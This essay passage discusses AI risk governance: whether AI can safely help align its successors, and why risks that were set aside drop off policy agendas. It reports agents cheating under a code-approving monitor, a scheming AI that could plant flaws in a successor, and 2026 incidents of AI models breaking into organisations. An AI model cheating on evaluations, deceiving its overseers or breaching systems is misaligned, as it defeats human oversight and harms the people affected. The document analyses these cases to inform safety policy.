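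Even correct studies can mislead when they share an assumption. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new system is scheming, and ten studies each give a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the studies are independent, each one halves the odds of scheming, and the chance falls to about 0.01 percent. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, they may provide no more evidence than one study, which leaves the chance at about 5 percent. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more studies than people can read.

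Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI for work like this. One is to train it on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. The other is to break a hard judgement into parts that are easier to check, for example by having two AI systems debate it. In 2023, OpenAI planned to rely on the same two ideas, and both still have serious unsolved problems.

Their paper argues its case without an experiment, and human research has many of the same weaknesses. AI may also be better at reviewing research than at writing it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. But both papers reviewed were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

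### Trusting the researcher first

Asking AI to make AI trustworthy is somewhat circular. The system doing the work has to be trustworthy already, or it could plant flaws in its successor and report no problems. If people knew how to make a system that trustworthy, they would already have solved part of the problem they wanted its help with.

People need to trust an AI less when they can check its results. Chen and colleagues kept the final test data from the agents and had a monitor approve each method's code before it ran. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, and none of the cheating produced a method that the study reported. But the monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have had the same blind spots, and the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid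 detection.

The usual proposal for work that people cannot check is to extend trust in small steps. People first become confident that a fairly weak system is not scheming. That system then helps them examine a slightly stronger one, which in turn helps with the next. Bowkis and colleagues describe the hope that each system can do the research needed to align its successor, as long as the gap between them stays small.

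Chen and colleagues tried one such step. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on improving the safety of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (the two scored 156 and 158 on a general index of AI ability). Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65 percent on an automated safety audit. The version that Anthropic released, after its full safety training, scored 72 percent. This is promising, but the early version had already received some safety training, and Sonnet was working to raise the model's score on the same audit that measured Sonnet's success.

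A long series of steps also gives errors more chances to creep in. If each step has a chance e of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance that all n steps go right is:

(1 − e)^n

With ten steps and a 2 percent error rate per check, the chance that every check is correct is about 82 percent. Using twenty steps of half the size doesn't help if the error rate only falls to 1 percent, because the chance is still about 82 percent. If the error rate falls to 0.5 percent, the chance rises to about 90 percent. Smaller steps are therefore safer only if the error rate falls by a larger proportion than the step size, and nobody has measured whether it does. The calculation also assumes that people were right about the first system, since a scheming one could corrupt every later check.

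Developers also have to keep the steps in capability small, which is hardest during an intelligence explosion, when each new system may be much more capable than the last and arrive sooner. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, which is enough time to run about five experiments as long as Sonnet's, one after another.

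## Why a risk that was set aside may not return to the agenda

Unlike Anthropic's 14-day wait, most of the deferrals in the earlier cases had no end date, and the risks fell off the agenda without a meeting where anyone proposed dropping them. AAAI's panel apparently never produced its final report, and the White House subcommittee kept its name while new officials gave it other work.

Ordinary procrastination, which the economist George Akerlof described in 1991, could explain much of why risks that were set aside stay off the agenda. Suppose a response costs an agency 10 whenever it acts, each year of delay adds 1 in expected harm, and the head of the agency gives this year's costs 20 percent more weight than later ones. Acting now feels like a cost of 12. Acting next year feels like 11, because the response counts as only 10 and the delay adds 1. She sincerely plans to act next year, but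 when next year comes she faces the same comparison and postpones again. After ten years, the expected harm from the delay equals the cost of the response, although she would never have chosen a ten-year delay over acting at once.

Staff turnover also makes it less likely that a risk that was set aside will be reviewed. If each new team has an 80 percent chance of taking over the duty to review it, the chance that the duty survives three handovers is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. The duty can disappear without anyone opposing it if someone leaves it out of a handover note.

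A risk that one office has forgotten can still return to the agenda through politics. Since the 1960s, political scientists have studied how problems gain and lose a government's attention.

### Issues that never reach a decision

In 1962 the American political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues who measured power by looking at who won disputed decisions, because that method misses disputes that never reach a decision. They argued that powerful people can also practise what they called nondecision-making, confining decisions to "safe" issues by shaping a community's values and the procedures of its institutions.

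Military AI may be an example of such a risk, because the mandate of the United Nations panel on AI excludes military uses. The panel's members can report that people are losing control of AI in banks or hospitals, but not in an army's targeting software. No government has to argue each year that military AI is safe, because the panel never raises the subject. Governments do discuss autonomous weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

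Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the idea of a nondecision confuses issues that someone secretly keeps off the agenda with issues that stay off it because of a general bias in how the community works. The difference matters to anyone who wants a risk back on the agenda. Earlier UN resolutions on AI had also left out military uses, so the drafters may have followed precedent. In that case, a country could propose a wider mandate before the members' terms end in 2029. If countries with AI-equipped armies insisted on excluding military uses, better evidence will not change their minds.

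### Attention that fades

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public alarm follows a regular cycle more than it follows real conditions, and he thought the public loses interest in most problems whether or not anyone solves them. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists his five stages. At first only experts worry. Then comes "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", when the public notices the problem and expects a quick solution. In the third stage people realise how much a solution would cost, and in the fourth their interest gradually declines. In the last stage the problem enters what Cahn, quoting Downs, calls "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals.

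Between 2023 and early 2026, governments' interest in the dangers of AI fell while the systems became much more capable. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and that November Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The next meeting in Paris, in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The New Delhi meeting a year later was called the AI Impact Summit. If the length of the tasks AI agents could complete doubled every seven months, the rate Bengio and colleagues cite, it grew about fourteenfold between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits.

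*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* tested Downs's idea and found that organisations are most active during the peak of public concern or just after it. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both institutes survived the decline in enthusiasm, though under new names without the word "safety". A government that wants somebody to return to a risk later should therefore appoint that person while people are still alarmed.

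Downs's critics say he made the decline in attention look too automatic, since new institutions and related issues can keep people's attention on a problem. Events in 2026 partly support them. Attention to loss of control rose again that summer in response to a real change in conditions, after AI systems had broken into companies.

### Short openings for new laws

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, explained in a 1984 book why attention so often fails to produce a policy. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his theory as three streams of activity: people noticing problems, specialists developing proposals, and politics, such as elections and changes in public mood. A government is likely to act only when someone joins all three during a "policy window". The window often closes before anyone can write a good proposal, so the proposal usually has to exist already.

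California's AI safety law fits this account well. In 2024 state legislators had a problem they cared about and a proposal, SB 1047, but political conditions were unfavorable, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025. On 1 July the US Senate voted to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, had a narrower bill ready, SB 53. He expanded it using the experts' advice, and Newsom signed it that September. Wiener could use the opening because he had kept working on a bill after the veto.

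Kingdon's theory explains laws better than it predicts them. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53 too, one could just as easily say the policy window had never opened. But the advice to draft early is sound either way, because a draft takes little work and can be kept for years.

### Waiting for an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people who wait for a clear signal about AI will wait until it is too late. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with an experiment from 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. A student who was alone reacted 75 percent of the time. If three students in a room had each reacted independently at that rate, the chance that at least one would react is:

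1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

In an experiment where smoke entered a room, only three of eight groups of three students reported it. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 percent reported it. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so each person sees the others looking calm and takes it as a sign that nothing is wrong.

When a fire alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. The alarm has this effect even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are drills or mistakes. Yudkowsky predicts that no event short of AGI itself will do the same for people worried about AGI. He expects warning signs, but thinks people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

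One of his reasons is that even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90 percent sure uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he built the reactor that did it. Everyone outside the leading project knows less than its members. He also argues that AI researchers tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels, but people at the frontier will always find their work hard, because companies pay them to work on problems that a student couldn't solve in a week.

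AI's successes are ambiguous too. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that a machine could play chess well without much general intelligence. A sceptic can argue that almost any other milestone didn't require much general intelligence either.

Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 AI researchers to support his doubts about confident forecasts. Researchers who were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast of an even chance within 44 years. Others, who were asked when every *occupation* could be automated, gave 121 years. Part of the gap may come from the order of the questions, because the second group first gave dates for several particular jobs. Either way, these forecasts are weak support for a policy that depends on the exact date.

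His most useful point is that postponing can become a habit. In its early years, his institute, MIRI, found that people who planned to donate "next year" often put it off again when that year came. Saying "later", he writes, "is addictive". He says anyone who means to work on AI safety later should spend a couple of hours every six months writing the best plan they can, and publish it even if it isn't good enough, which gives that person a regular review date. He has a harder test for people who see nothing useful to do yet, based on an analogy from Stuart Russell. If aliens were due to land in thirty years, anyone who advised waiting would need a schedule of what to start and when, or they would just be procrastinating.

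Yudkowsky also proposes a "law of continued failure", according to which an institution that ignores a large, obvious danger will not suddenly act well when it gets an uncertain sign that the danger is near. This is too strong, since Parliament did act on mine tips after the Aberfan disaster. But Parliament acted only after the disaster, and with some AI risks there may be no chance to act afterwards.

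Katja Grace, who led the survey of researchers, disputed the central claim. Grace (2021) took Yudkowsky to mean that no development in AI would make alarm socially acceptable instead of embarrassing. In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, she points out that worrying about climate change, the ozone layer, recombinant DNA or nuclear weapons seems not to have become acceptable at any single moment, yet people took a lot of care over all of them. Acceptance can grow gradually, as more experts speak up and surveys record what they think. Grace also suggests that people could build fire alarms, since an alarm works through social agreement. One such alarm is the rule that a notice goes out when an asteroid has a 1 percent chance of impact. Astronomers agreed on the rule beforehand, so nobody has to feel embarrassed about sending the notice.

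One of Yudkowsky's readers added that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drilled them to. A government could rehearse its response to an AI incident in the same way.

### The response to the incidents of 2026

The summer of 2026 was a good test of Yudkowsky's prediction. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some of which had taken place months earlier. In September OpenAI said that its agents had probed US government websites.

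Yudkowsky got one important detail wrong when he expected the heads of major AI groups to keep writing articles against alarm until the very end. Dario Amodei instead called for slower progress in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman publicly agreed. Both men briefed the UN Security Council that month. Their companies also paused some of their own work, at real cost. Worrying about losing control of AI had become fairly respectable in the AI industry.

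There was still no agreement on what to do. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. President Trump rejected new guardrails in mid-September, according to Axios, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. The main measures differ greatly in whom they bind.

| Measure | What it contains | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
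| Employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | A public appeal | Nobody |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September 2026 | Outside evaluators working inside companies, coordination in the industry, global cooperation | Nobody by law; Anthropic promised to admit evaluators and OpenAI said it would match this |
| US–China dialogue, announced 25 September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents and further talks | Nobody outside the two governments |
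| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody by law, though six companies signed |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers | Large developers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Large developers, with fines |

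Of these measures, only the two state laws bind developers, and legislators passed both in 2025, before any of these incidents. The EU's AI Act, which also binds developers, is older still. This fits Kingdon's account, since the state laws were finished when the problem became obvious and no federal law was.

Even the Californian law may not cover an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in involved none of these. Developers must also report if a model deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute each of those conditions. California could fix this by requiring developers to report any unauthorised attack by a model on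 someone else's computers.

The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to hand over documents. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating several AI developers, but Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the inquiry wasn't a response to that incident.

On 4 October Trump then gave the problem to a named official, choosing Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". That meets part of the fifth condition for a sensible deferral, which the 2009 panel and the 2016 report met only briefly, but the accord gives Clayton no legal power over the companies that signed it. In November OpenAI and Anthropic went further on their own, with outside examiners and the 14-day wait, but at the end of the month Amodei was still asking for a federal law.

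Yudkowsky's test for people who say they are too uncertain to act is to imagine that everyone agrees on the odds of AGI arriving within a certain number of years, and on the right policy response. If they would then support the policy without hesitation, uncertainty about the date was not what had held them back. By autumn 2026 much of the embarrassment had gone, but agreement on the policy was still missing. Governments can work towards that agreement by negotiating and drafting a policy before the next incident, and if Downs is right, they should do so soon.

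### Whether one worry crowds out another

Some critics want to keep loss of control off the agenda because they think it draws attention away from harms AI already causes. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects their reactions to the extinction statement. Ryan Calo wanted people to concentrate on privacy, bias and environmental damage, since these are "actually happening". Mark Riedl argued that research money and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson suspected a political motive and called the statement regulatory interference aimed at the European Union's coming AI law. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

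*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords similarly said apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The Lords also accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out and that there were no early-warning indicators. Without such indicators, setting the danger aside is risky because policymakers would not know when to return to it.

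Sætra and Danaher answer that companies routinely manage likely, small risks and unlikely, huge ones together. A chemical firm, for example, deals with this year's spills while also planning for the possibility that its whole business stops being viable. They suggest placing AI risks on a grid of likelihood and impact, then deciding whether to tolerate, reduce or transfer each one, or to stop the activity that causes it. This would make some arguments clearer, but the grid does not record how long a response takes or when to reassess a risk, and a committee that marks loss of control "tolerate" needs to know both. Sætra and Danaher also admit that the method won't persuade people who think the talk of extinction serves a hidden agenda.

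In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu urged people to stop worrying about superintelligence and worry about the damage AI was already doing. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that concern about one problem does not usually reduce concern about another. He compared Acemoglu's argument to others of the same form, such as telling people to worry less about police brutality because the police also fake evidence. He thought this would be odd, since anyone who cares about one will probably care more about the other.

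The parallel is persuasive for related problems, but people do sometimes treat dangers as competing. Early in 2020, some commentators told the public to worry about flu instead of the new coronavirus. Whether one danger displaces another also depends on what is scarce. People can worry about two things at once, but a legislature can't use the same afternoon to debate two bills in full.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Two took place in the United States and one was split between the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.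 The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The reading did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, and in the first study it raised their rating of AI's ability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

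The critics' best evidence comes from the second study, in which people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, the result just missed the usual standard for significance (adjusted P = 0.051). The third study, which was larger, found no such drop, so any effect of this kind on public concern is probably small.

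*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. They don't prove that, because participants only read a few headlines and answered a survey, which is very different from following years of news coverage. More importantly, the experiments measured public concern, while Riedl's complaint was partly about research funding. A ministry with twenty researchers has to divide them among the risks, even if survey participants rate every risk as highly concerning.

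Evidence about budgets, staff and legislative time is scattered, and nobody seems to have measured systematically how much work on one AI risk takes away from work on others. Small bodies with a fixed capacity do set some risks aside to work on others. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The International AI Safety Report dropped bias, privacy and copyright in 2026 to concentrate on the most capable systems. These cases support critics who say that attention to loss of control displaces other risks, although in Britain crime and national security gained at least as much attention as loss of control did.

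Larger institutions have often dealt with both nearer and more distant AI risks. President Biden's 2023 order covered safety tests for the most powerful models as well as discrimination by algorithms. In California, Governor Newsom signed a law to protect children who use companion chatbots two weeks after he signed SB 53, which covers the most powerful models. In Britain, however, a nearer concern delayed action on a more distant one when ministers put off their bill on the most powerful models, partly to add provisions on copyright.

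Attention to present harms might even help a deferred risk return to the agenda. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the same rules would also help with both kinds of harm. Sætra and Danaher mention algorithm audits and bans on military uses of AI as measures both camps could support. The ban would cover an area that the UN panel has to leave out.
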